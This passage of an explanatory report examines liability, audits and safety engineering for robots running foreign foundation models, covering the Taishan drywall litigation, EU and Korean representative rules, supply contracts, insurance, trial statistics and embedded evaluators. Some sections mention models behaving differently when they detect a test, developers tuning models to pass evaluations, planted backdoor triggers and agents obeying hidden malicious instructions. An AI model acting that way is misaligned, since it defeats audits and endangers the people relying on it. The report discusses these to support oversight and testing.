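Taishan ignored the first lawsuits, so in May 2010 the court issued a default judgment awarding $2.6 million for seven homes. On the last day for an appeal, Taishan appeared and argued that the court had no jurisdiction, a dispute that took four years to resolve. In April 2011, 13 lawyers flew to Hong Kong to question Taishan's witnesses, but the session broke down in disputes over translation and objections. The judge, Eldon Fallon, traveled to Hong Kong the following January to preside over a second attempt.

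Two panels of the appeals court confirmed jurisdiction in 2014, but Taishan still did not pay. When it missed a hearing about its assets, Fallon fined it $40,000 for contempt and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it took part in the proceedings. Taishan returned to court in February 2015 and paid the 2010 judgment the next month.

The homeowners had also sued CNBM Group, a Chinese state-owned group linked to Taishan. Fallon dismissed that claim in 2016 because American law protects companies that are instruments of a foreign state from lawsuits unless an exception applies, and CNBM Group had not itself made or sold drywall in the United States. A person injured by a robot could face the same obstacle when suing a state-owned group that controls a model supplier.

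Taishan agreed in 2019 to pay $248 million to settle the claims of almost 4,000 people, and Fallon approved the deal in January 2020. After $47.1 million in lawyers' fees and $2.8 million in expenses, an average of about $50,000 was left for each known claimant. The family in Knauf's test case had been awarded nearly $137,000 for repairs alone. The lawyers representing the claimants as a group, together with their staff, recorded more than 109,000 hours from 2014 to August 2019. Associated Press' *$248 Million Settlement Reached with Chinese Drywall Maker* reports that the drywall also sickened residents. Claimants had to give up their personal injury claims, but the settlement paid nothing for them.

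Fallon considered the settlement fair mainly because a larger judgment might have been worthless. Taishan had few or no assets in the United States, and no treaty requires China to enforce American judgments. Chinese courts have enforced a few since 2017 on the basis of reciprocity, but claimants can't rely on this. The United States also has no general treaty with any country on enforcing judgments, so enforcing a German judgment against an American supplier depends on the law of the state where the supplier has assets. Most states enforce foreign awards of compensation, and the largest American suppliers also have assets in Europe.

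The ban on doing business probably put pressure on Taishan's affiliates, but it would have little effect on a laboratory that publishes open weights and sells nothing in the country. A supplier that licenses its model for a fee is more exposed, because a court can often order domestic robot makers to pay the claimant the fees they owe the supplier.

### Who can stand in for the supplier

Some laws give claimants or regulators a closer party to deal with. Under the European Union's product liability directive, if a manufacturer is outside the Union, its importer and authorized representative are liable for damages alongside it. If neither exists, a company that stores, packs and ships the product can be liable. If the victim can find none of these firms, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Online platforms may also be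 liable, according to Zurich's *AI poses new challenge for product liability* (2026).

Importer liability helps victims most when the whole robot comes from abroad. If a Chinese company ships humanoids to Rotterdam, the importer is liable for their defects, including defects in an American model inside them. But when a German robot maker downloads a foreign checkpoint, the rule gives the victim nobody new to sue. The German firm might count as the model's importer, but it is already liable as the robot's manufacturer.

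The liability directive defines an authorized representative as anyone in the Union with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer. The Union's AI Act separately requires some foreign AI developers to appoint representatives, and the directive's definition seems broad enough to include these representatives too. A consultancy that agreed to handle a supplier's paperwork could therefore be liable when a robot scalds someone. The consultancy would be wise to insist on insurance or a deposit from the supplier before agreeing.

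Korea's AI Basic Act requires a foreign AI company without a Korean address to appoint a local representative if it passes any of three thresholds. The US International Trade Administration lists them as total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI-service revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million Korean users a day. A company that has been fined for ignoring a government order to correct or suspend its service may also need a representative.

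The representative answers government inquiries and handles safety reports, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation* adds that the representative must check whether a system counts as "high impact" and meets the safety requirements. None of these duties involves compensating an injured person. A supplier that fails to appoint a representative can be fined up to 30 million won (about $21,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

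IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticizes the Act's thresholds for exempting all but the largest foreign technology companies. Among suppliers of robot models, the thresholds would probably cover NVIDIA and Google but not a small laboratory whose open checkpoint runs in thousands of robots. The older product liability law would help a Korean victim more, since it treats the importer of a finished robot as its manufacturer.

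In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to appoint an agent to accept court papers before making its system available. Under the U.S. Senate text, the Attorney General would publish a register of agents and could ask a court to stop a developer that had not appointed one. The bill does not make the agent liable for damages or state that appointing one amounts to accepting an American court's jurisdiction. A broader draft from Senator Blackburn's office has sections with the same headings.

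The bill could also help with jurisdiction because it would create a federal claim. A federal court can hear a claim under federal law against a foreign company that has enough contact with the country as a whole, even if no single state's courts could hear it. Product liability claims now arise under state law, so this rule rarely helps them. A federal claim would remove much of the difficulty that Nicastro faced.

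| Substitute | Role | Liable for damages? |
|---|---|---|
| EU importer | Places the foreign product on the market | Yes |
| EU authorized representative | Acts for the manufacturer under a written mandate | Yes |
| EU distributor | Sells the product on | Only if it fails to name a responsible firm in time |
| Korean domestic representative | Deals with the government | No |
| Agent under the AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Accepts court papers | No |
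| Deployer under the AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Uses the system | Yes, if nobody can make the developer pay |

Many American states already hold sellers strictly liable for defective products, and some that normally excuse an innocent seller make an exception when the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A shop that sells imported humanoids may therefore have to pay for harm caused by a fault in the robots' foundation model, even if it knew nothing about the model.

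### What the supply contract allows the robot maker to recover

A robot maker that has compensated a victim will want recourse, meaning reimbursement from the supplier. European law gives it a right to seek contributions from other liable firms under national rules, but the contract between the two companies may reduce that right to very little. Several kinds of clause matter:

- A warranty is a promise about the product, for example that the model meets a stated success rate on a particular robot. If the promise is false, the robot maker can claim for breach of contract without proving a defect.
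- An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses, such as compensation it has to pay to victims. It can also run the other way, so that the robot maker has to protect the supplier.
- A liability cap limits the total that one company can recover from the other. Software suppliers often set it at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months.
- A choice-of-law clause determines which country's law governs the contract. German courts review standard terms even between businesses and may strike down an unreasonable cap, which gives a supplier a reason to choose another country's law.

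Zurich advises companies to pay particular attention to "hold harmless or recovery clauses" in their contracts with AI suppliers. An arbitration clause also helps when the supplier is foreign. More than 170 countries, including China, the United States, Japan and Korea, belong to the New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. A robot maker could therefore have a better chance of collecting in China with an arbitration award from Singapore than with a court judgment from Ohio. The victim normally can't use arbitration this way because they have no contract with the supplier.

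Suppliers also limit how customers may use their models. In the model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model, Google DeepMind tells users to exercise discretion before using its robotics models in production, commercial or public settings. It bars the use of these models in safety-critical work, such as healthcare, transportation and any area where safety procedures are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

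That clearly excludes the hospital robot. It may also exclude the humanoid that serves tea, since a malfunction could foreseeably scald someone. Read literally, the last example could cover almost any robot strong enough to be useful, depending on which areas count as ones where safety procedures are vital. This fits badly with Google DeepMind's advertising and its trial in car factories, although partners such as Mercedes-Benz may have negotiated their own terms.

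The card for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, the company's model that runs on the robot itself, has no such ban. But it warns that Google DeepMind tested the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots, so the evaluation did not cover the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control. A maker that put this model in a walking humanoid would break no rule on the card, but would struggle to argue later that the supplier had vouched for that use.

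Google's 2024 API terms already prohibited customers from using the service clinically or using "Preview" services in production, and made them responsible for how they used the output. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* summarizes a later version that adds the ban on safety-critical robotics and makes the developer solely responsible for the actions the service performs.

Open licenses usually allow more uses but offer even less recourse. Apache 2.0, which may or may not apply to GR00T, permits any lawful use, including in hospitals. Under it, the supplier provides the software "as is", without warranties, and is not liable for damages as far as the law allows. A robot maker may offer its own customers a warranty, but only on its own behalf, and it must protect the supplier against any claims arising from that warranty.

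None of these terms binds the person who was scalded, who never agreed to them. The supplier can still cite a ban on medical use as a warning to the robot maker, or as evidence that it could not have expected its model to be in a hospital. That argument is weaker if the supplier knew how customers were using the model and kept collecting fees. The ban poses the greatest risk to the robot maker, which may lose any promised indemnity and owe the supplier damages for breach of contract.

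The AI LEAD Act would bar developers from including clauses in their contracts with deployers that unreasonably limit liability for harm caused by the AI system. The bill defines "deployer" broadly, so the term may cover a robot maker. It doesn't specify when a liability cap becomes unreasonable.

### How insurance treats many claims with one cause

A product liability policy usually has a deductible, which the company pays itself, and limits on what the insurer pays for each "occurrence" and for the whole year. When one defect harms many people, how much the insurer pays depends on how many occurrences the harm counts as. Many policies include a batch clause, which treats all claims from the same defect as one occurrence.

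Suppose one maker's humanoids scald 600 people and the maker owes each of them $50,000, or $30 million in total. Its insurance policy has a deductible of $10,000 per occurrence and limits of $10 million per occurrence and $20 million per year. If every scald is a separate occurrence, the losses above the deductible are $40,000 each, or $24 million in total, and the insurer pays the annual limit of $20 million. With a batch clause, which treats all the scalds as one occurrence, it pays only $10 million. But if the deductible were $40,000, the clause would help the maker, because the insurer would pay only $6 million for separate occurrences.

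A batch clause applies only within one company's policy, so an insurer that covers the makers of household, warehouse and hospital robots may have to pay the full limit on all three policies for one faulty checkpoint. The insurer appears to have spread its risk over three industries, but it can't know that the robots share a foundation model unless it asks on its application forms which model each robot uses.

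Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. Verisk's definition covers systems that are trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. A robot maker could argue that a VLA produces movements, not content, and an insurer could reply that a movement is a response to an instruction. The definition is a much better fit for a planner that returns text. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for any use of AI, but for management and professional liability policies rather than product liability.

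Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures. A robot maker should check whether such a policy covers physical injury, because many AI products cause only financial losses. Zurich expects the new European rules to make claims more expensive to defend, even when the defendant wins, because courts can order much more disclosure.

### A hypothetical: three makers and one capped supplier

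In this invented example, the home, warehouse and hospital robots all run licensed weights from the same foreign supplier, and their shared fault with glass causes $50 million in claims. The home robot's maker owes $30 million for the 600 scalds. The hospital robot's maker owes $18 million to patients who missed medicines. The warehouse robot's maker owes its customers $2 million under its sales contracts, because the fault stopped their lines.

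Each supply contract entitles the maker to full reimbursement, up to a cap equal to the previous year's license fees. Each maker also has product liability insurance with a batch clause and a limit of $10 million per occurrence. The policies don't cover the warehouse customers' purely financial losses. The amounts are in millions of dollars and ignore deductibles.

| Maker | Owes | Supplier pays (cap) | Insurer pays | Shortfall |
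|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home robot | 30 | 3 | 10 | 17 |
| Hospital robot | 18 | 1.5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Warehouse robot | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 50 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The supplier pays a tenth of the losses that its model caused. The first maker may be worse off than the table shows, because an insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over the policyholder's right to reimbursement. If the insurer takes the supplier's $3 million, the maker's shortfall grows to $20 million.

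A higher cap helps only if the supplier can pay. With a cap of $20 million in each contract, the supplier would owe $20 million to the first maker, $18 million to the second and $2 million to the third. If the only asset the makers can reach is an insurance policy that pays $20 million for the whole batch of claims, each maker gets half of what it is owed. The makers would gain more from a requirement that the supplier carry enough insurance, or from the right to withhold license fees while a claim is open.

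If the shortfall bankrupts the first maker, its unpaid customers can still sue the supplier, and the cap doesn't apply to them. But they have no arbitration clause and no license fees to withhold, and they may spend years establishing which court can hear the case. If the makers had used open weights under Apache 2.0, the supplier would probably owe them nothing under the license, and the makers' combined shortfall would be $30 million.

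## What a deployer can find out about a model it did not train

Because compensation from a foreign supplier is uncertain, deployers have good reason to look for faults before the robot hurts anyone. Any deployer can test the robot. Whether they can learn more depends on who holds the model's weights and training records, and on what the supplier must disclose.

### What an audit would have to establish

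*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit as a structured evaluation of how well a model and the methods behind it meet specific criteria. For a robot, the criteria have to concern harm in a particular place. A hospital needs to know how often the robot, with its particular cameras and gripper, will lose a vial on the hospital's own wards, and what makes that more likely. It also needs to know which checkpoint and backbone the robot runs, whether the results will hold after the next update, and whether someone could have planted a fault. After an accident, the parties will want to know whether the fault came from the supplier's checkpoint or the robot maker's adaptation.

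Casper and colleagues classify audits by the auditor's access. With "black-box" access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs, as a customer of a remote service does. "White-box" access adds the weights and the model's internal calculations, and lets the auditor retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, training data, documentation and the developer's test results. The table applies these levels to a robot.

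| Question | Remote access | Weights | Weights and training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it fail in this building? | Trials, while the version stays online | Trials, repeatable for years | The same |
| Has the model changed since the last test? | Only if the supplier says so or the outputs differ | Yes, by comparing files | Yes, and what changed in training |
| Which unusual images make it fail? | Trial and error | A search guided by the weights | A search aimed at gaps in the data |
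| Did adaptation cause the fault? | Rarely clear | Often clear, by comparing two checkpoints | Often clear, and the records may show why |
| Did someone plant a trigger? | Found only by luck | Sometimes found | Sometimes found, with suspicious data as a lead |

One argument against relying on outside tests is that a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model to pass them without fixing the flaw. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected an official test. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small change to an image disturbs the output most, and can use the training records to check whether the data included any glass cups.

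Google took the opposite view in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests more moderately. It treats them as the minimum for any informative audit because they provide concrete evidence about the actual system, work regardless of its internal design and carry less risk than deeper access.

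Testing the complete robot is essential, because neither the weights nor the training records include the controller or the gripper. But the paper's point that an AI system is easy to query repeatedly applies only partly to robots. An auditor can run thousands of recorded images through a VLA overnight. In a real task, however, each image depends on the robot's previous movement, so the auditor needs a physical trial or a simulator.

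Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) extends the argument to the supplier's organization. It argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late for risks that arise while a company uses a model internally, that they miss the company's procedures, and that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The point about procedures matters most for robots. No test of Falcon in June 2024 would have revealed that CrowdStrike sent new files to every customer at once.

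### How many failure-free trials it takes

Suppose a robot fails each trial with the same probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a deployer can say with 95% confidence that the robot's true failure rate is no higher than 1%. If the rate were higher, at least 95% of such test series would have included a failure. The robot may fail much less often than that, but the test can't show it.

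The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a tester needs about 3 million failure-free hours. A thousand robots running 20 hours a day would take 150 days to reach that total, and a single robot would take about 411 years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 237 days for the thousand robots. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation for self-driving cars in 2016 and found that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers.

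A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. Google DeepMind did not disclose that number for its 96% success rate in the Mercedes-Benz trial. The upper limit on the robot's failure rate is about 12% if it succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, but about 5% if it succeeded in 960 of 1,000.

### Why the count weakens or starts again

Trials in the same place resemble one another. If a tester runs 100 trials in each of 30 homes, and the outcomes within a home have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth only about

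3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 275

independent ones. The limit rises from 0.1% to about 1%. For the same number of trials, a tester learns more from many homes than from many repetitions in a few. The result also holds only for homes like the ones in the test, and a robot that has only worked in bright kitchens remains untested in dim ones.

Random trials are a poor way to find rare triggers. If a dangerous combination of objects and light occurs once in 100,000 tasks, 3,000 random trials have a 3% chance of including it. Testing a condition directly takes far fewer trials, but is possible only if someone has thought of that condition. Suppose a household robot handles glass in one task out of 200. After 300 trials with glass and no failures, its failures with glass should affect fewer than one in 20,000 of all its tasks. Random testing would need 60,000 trials without a failure to support the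 same conclusion.

An update also weakens the evidence because, strictly speaking, the count of operating hours restarts with each new checkpoint. If the supplier releases a checkpoint every 30 days, a maker would need 5,000 robots running 20 hours a day to collect 3 million hours before the next one arrives. Even distinguishing a version that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 95% of the time takes about 430 trials of each.

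Replaying old camera images through the old and new versions of a model is much cheaper than running physical trials. It shows where the versions' outputs differ, so engineers can concentrate those trials on the situations that produce different outputs. A maker that has stored the weights can do this at any time, but a customer of a remote service has to finish before the supplier shuts down the old version.

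### How researchers test robot models now

Published tests use far fewer trials than these calculations require. Yuan and colleagues ran each of the 42 tasks in the simulated test RoboDojo six times, for a total of 252 attempts. That is enough to compare average scores, but six attempts are too few to estimate the failure rate on any one task precisely. A robot that succeeded all six times could still have a failure rate of up to 39% on that task.

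The results also depend on software that the model's supplier may not have written. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts with one set of connecting software and 46.7% with the researchers' own. With the researchers' software, it succeeded in 80.6% of attempts at tasks that tested memory but only 20.8% of attempts at tasks that required precision. A robot maker that reads a supplier's score needs to know which connecting software the test used, and a hospital that wants a robot to handle glass vials should look at the precision score rather than the average.

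Real-world trials are slower and usually fewer. Han and colleagues tested each camera setup only 20 times with glass cups, so the small advantage of their paired cameras could easily be due to chance.

### How well simulation predicts reality

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's robotics team, reports one of the largest comparisons. The team adapted Veo, Google's video generator, to robot data. The result is a learned world model, which takes a first image and the robot's planned movements and generates video of what the robot's four cameras would see. The VLA then responds to that video as it would to real camera footage. A conventional simulator instead calculates physics from models of objects that engineers build by hand.

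The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot, using eight versions of an on-device Gemini Robotics model and five tasks. Under familiar conditions, the simulator ranked the versions accurately, but it predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved. The team then added toys as distractions, changed the background or asked for an unfamiliar object. For the best version, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would reduce success the most, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.86. All the versions handled unfamiliar objects so badly that the simulator had difficulty distinguishing between the versions.

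A buyer could use such a simulator to choose between two checkpoints, but not to calculate how often a robot will spill tea. The comparison also covers only one kind of robot, and the team had trained the simulator on that robot's data, so another maker would have to repeat the work for its own machine. Results from separate tests can diverge further. Yuan and colleagues report that the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored nearly three times as high as π0.5 in simulation. On 19 tasks with real robots, it scored 53.5 and π0.5 scored 47.75. The tasks differed, so the gap between the simulated and real results doesn't measure the simulator's error, but a buyer who expected a threefold advantage on the real tasks would have been wrong.

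Hazards found in simulation are real evidence against a model. Google DeepMind's team had an AI model invent scenes in which an ordinary request could go wrong, for example because a person was present or the robot had to hold a cup upright. The robot's vision-language-action (VLA) model behaved unsafely in some of the simulated scenes, and the team reproduced examples on the real robot. Finding no hazards is only weak evidence in a model's favor, because the simulator may draw glass or liquid incorrectly.

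### ASIMOV-Agentic and tests of judgment

Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic safety test with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. According to Parada, it measures whether the reasoning model will refuse unsafe tool calls, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person for help when uncertain. The model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports "significant gains" on other safety tests without giving figures, and refers to a technical report for the new evaluations.

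The ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark builds on ASIMOV-2.0, an earlier test from the same company. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, summarizes three weaknesses that the earlier test found. Models understood dangers better in text than in video. None reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body. The smaller models that fit on a robot scored lower than large ones on remote servers, which is a problem for robots that must work without a connection. *ARC* considers ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it does not certify a whole system or determine what a given robot may do at a given site.

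A planner could pass such a test and still be part of a robot that scalds someone. Bringing tea to an older person is a reasonable request, so the planner has no reason to refuse it. The error occurs in the layer below, when the VLA puts the hand in the wrong place, and the planner may report no uncertainty because it misjudges the glass too.

Other safety tests also mostly measure judgment. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench, which gives AI agents 750 tasks in simulated homes, 450 of them hazardous. The agents refused only 5% to 10% of the hazardous instructions. According to the review, tests for robots and similar agents are still concentrated in household simulators, so a hospital or warehouse has even less published evidence to draw on than a family does.

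### What open weights leave hidden

A firm that downloads a checkpoint can see every weight in it, but cannot tell from the weights what the robot will do or what the training data contained. It usually learns how the model responds to an image by running the model on that image.

Hidden triggers make this worse. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a trigger that no practical amount of outside testing will find. They also proved that, for some simple kinds of network, even an inspector with the weights and the training data could not tell the altered model from a clean one. The second proof does not cover models as complex as a VLA, and real attackers may hide their triggers less well. Inspection can therefore expose a trigger, but finding none does not prove that the model is clean.

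If the digital fingerprint of the model file matches the one the supplier published, nobody has altered the file since. This protects the deployer against a third party who republishes a doctored copy, but not against a supplier that planted a fault itself or unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

Weights are still worth having for the tests they allow. A supplier that fears theft could offer what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis through a controlled connection but can't copy the weights.

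### What the EU AI Act requires suppliers to disclose

Under Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, the supplier of a general-purpose AI model must give companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems documentation that provides a good understanding of what it can and cannot do. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, forms of input and output, and license. The supplier must also describe how to integrate the model and, where applicable, the type and origin of its training data.

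The list doesn't expressly require success rates, results of safety tests, a record of known failures or notice before each update. Suppliers must give the authorities more detailed technical documentation, but only on request. Under this article, only the firm that builds on the model has a right to the listed information, not a hospital or family that buys the finished robot.

Open models are partly exempt. A supplier that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source license doesn't have to provide the documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A robot maker that downloads an exempt model has the weights but may get little explanation with them.

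It is also uncertain whether a VLA is a general-purpose model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested a rough test based on how much computing was used in training and whether the model can generate language, images or video. A planner that returns text could meet this test, but a VLA that outputs only movements would not. However, the Act's own definition depends on how wide a range of tasks a model can perform, so a supplier that advertises its VLA for every kind of robot makes it more likely to be classed as general-purpose.

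The model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 shows how little such a document can contain. Google DeepMind describes the training data in one sentence, as images, text, and robot sensor and action data. Its safety evaluations tracked collision rates and movement quality, but the card doesn't give the results. The company does disclose that the model has trouble with unfamiliar tasks and with robots that have many joints, which is useful to anyone planning a humanoid. Robot makers can ask for further information they need to understand the model, and under the European Union's voluntary code of practice, which Google has signed, suppliers normally have 14 days to answer.

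### Government tests of foreign models

Governments have tested foreign language models, but none appears to have published a test of a foreign robot model. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards agency NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. When testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

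Britain has tested foreign models. In 2024 its AI Safety Institute and the American equivalent tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by the American company Anthropic, for skills in biology, hacking and software development, and for the strength of its safeguards.

The results on hidden instructions could matter for a robot's planner, which may read a hostile note through its camera. But none of these tests measured whether a model can find the edge of a glass. Governments choose what to test according to their own concerns. The American study also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which matters little to a Korean factory deciding between a Chinese and an American VLA.

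### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In late 2026 two American AI companies began to give outsiders far more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to get access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove information in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

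The first results show the limits of this arrangement for outside readers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. A robot maker that received such a report about its supplier would have to trust the evaluator instead of the supplier. That is an improvement, but the maker still couldn't check the reasoning.

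OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward. Goodfire will analyze the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

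Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Assessors receive the access each evaluation needs. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that outside researchers warned the limits could prevent a definitive finding.

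These programs examine general-purpose models for deception and loss of control, and do not test robot models for physical mistakes. But they show that a supplier can let outsiders see its training records without publishing them. Robot makers that share a supplier could jointly ask for the same access and split the cost. They would have to negotiate the terms themselves. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

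### Relying on parts that nobody can inspect

A robot maker might reply that firms often depend on parts they can't inspect. Carmakers buy sealed chips, and hospitals run software whose code they have never seen. Regulators in medicine and banking permit this, but with conditions.

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls bought-in code without adequate development records "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. A device maker may use it, but must specify what the software has to do, identify the exact version, consider how its failure could cause harm and, where failure could injure someone, review the supplier's published list of known faults. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration's guidance on off-the-shelf software goes further for the riskiest uses and expects the device maker to show that the supplier's development methods were adequate, for example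 by auditing them. If that is impossible, the software may not be appropriate for the device.

In 2011, American bank supervisors issued guidance that covered models bought from vendors. Banks were to get evidence from the vendor of how it had built and tested the model, then validate the model for their own use. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank had to rely more on comparing the model with alternatives and checking how its output changed with the input. The bank also needed a plan in case the vendor withdrew the model.

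The reply is partly right that not knowing a part's inner workings need not rule out using it. But in the precedents, other kinds of knowledge made up for this, and a robot maker often lacks those too. Suppliers of foundation models rarely publish anything like a list of known faults, and a remote model may change version. The comparison with physical parts is weaker still, because a shelf that holds 100 kilograms will also hold 50, but a VLA that handles a large cup and a small one may drop a medium-sized one.

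### What a household, a hospital and a robot maker can learn

A household can learn very little about the model. It can ask the seller which foundation model the robot uses and whether updates install automatically, and it can test the robot with its own glasses and cold water. Twenty trials without a spill would still be compatible with a failure rate of 14%, but a family that sees two spills in the first five has learned something important from a simple test. For anything more, the household depends on the maker, a consumer-testing organization or a public authority.

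A hospital can do much better because it controls the place where the robot works. If the robot makes 30 trial deliveries a day with dummy vials, ten days without a failure will put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1%. The hospital should include conditions it suspects will cause failures, such as clear vials under night lighting, and repeat the important trials after every update. In its purchase contract, it can require the name of the checkpoint, the maker's test results and notice of changes. It can't establish alone whether a fault lies in the supplier's checkpoint, or whether a robot in another hospital has already failed the same way. A limit of 1% may also be far too high for a medicine that a patient can't miss, in which case the nurse still has to count the vials.

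A large robot maker can learn nearly everything that testing can reveal. With open weights, it can compare the original and adapted checkpoints, search for images that cause failures, and keep a collection of past mistakes to test each new version against. Twenty robots, each attempting a task 30 times an hour, would complete 3,000 trials in five hours. Without the weights, the maker's size gives it some power to negotiate for records or an independent evaluator. But it can't prove before launch that dangerous failures will occur less than once in a million hours. If Hyundai puts 25,000 robots to work for 20 hours a day in its own and Kia's factories, they will together reach 3 million hours in six days, but people will already be working beside them.

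## Safeguards that do not depend on understanding the model

A robot maker can build the machine so that most mistakes cause little harm, which matters because testing before launch can't show that the robot's model will almost never make a dangerous one. Daniele Pucci, head of the humanoid maker Generative Bionics, points out in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) that being clever on average is different from being safe in the worst case. Limits on force, speed and workspace deal with the worst case, and they work the same way whichever model sends the commands.

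### Limits on force, speed and workspace

A workspace limit keeps the arm out of places it should not enter, such as the space above a bed. A speed limit makes collisions milder and gives people more time to move away. A force limit caps how hard the arm can press, which matters most when it traps someone against a wall.

Speed and force are connected. ISO, the international standards body, published a technical specification in 2016 for robots that work beside people (ISO/TS 15066). It treats a collision as a moving mass hitting a spring, which gives a maximum speed of

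v = F / √(μk), with μ = 1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

F is the highest permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, m₁ is the mass of the body part, and m₂ is the mass of the robot's moving part. For a brief blow to the chest, the specification uses a force of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per meter and a body-part mass of 40 kilograms. An arm with a moving mass of 5 kilograms may therefore travel at up to 0.84 meters per second. If a 60-kilogram humanoid walks into someone with its whole weight, the limit drops to 0.36 meters per second.

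ISO wrote these limits for workplaces, so they may be too high for a child or a frail older person. They are also meant for blunt contact, and even a gentle push with a kitchen knife is dangerous.

A robot can also stop before anyone touches it. Suppose its sensors and brakes need 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop an arm moving at 1 meter per second. A person walking toward it at 1.6 meters per second covers 64 centimeters in those 0.4 seconds, and the arm covers another 25. The robot therefore has to begin stopping when the person is 89 centimeters away, plus a margin for sensor error. That distance is practical in a warehouse, but in a small kitchen the robot would hardly ever move.

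### A stop that the model can't override

These limits protect people only if something independent of the model enforces them. Makers of industrial robots use a separate safety controller with its own sensors and means of stopping the motors. A common target is "performance level d" in the standard ISO 13849-1, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can demonstrate this for a safety controller because it has few parts, with known failure rates, and duplicates the critical ones. To support the same claim for a model, they would need to run it for about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure.

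Stopping a robot outright is crude, so some designs hand control to a simpler program instead. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this approach in 2001. A complex controller runs the machine as long as a simple, verified controller could still bring it to safety. The simple controller takes over just before it would lose that ability.

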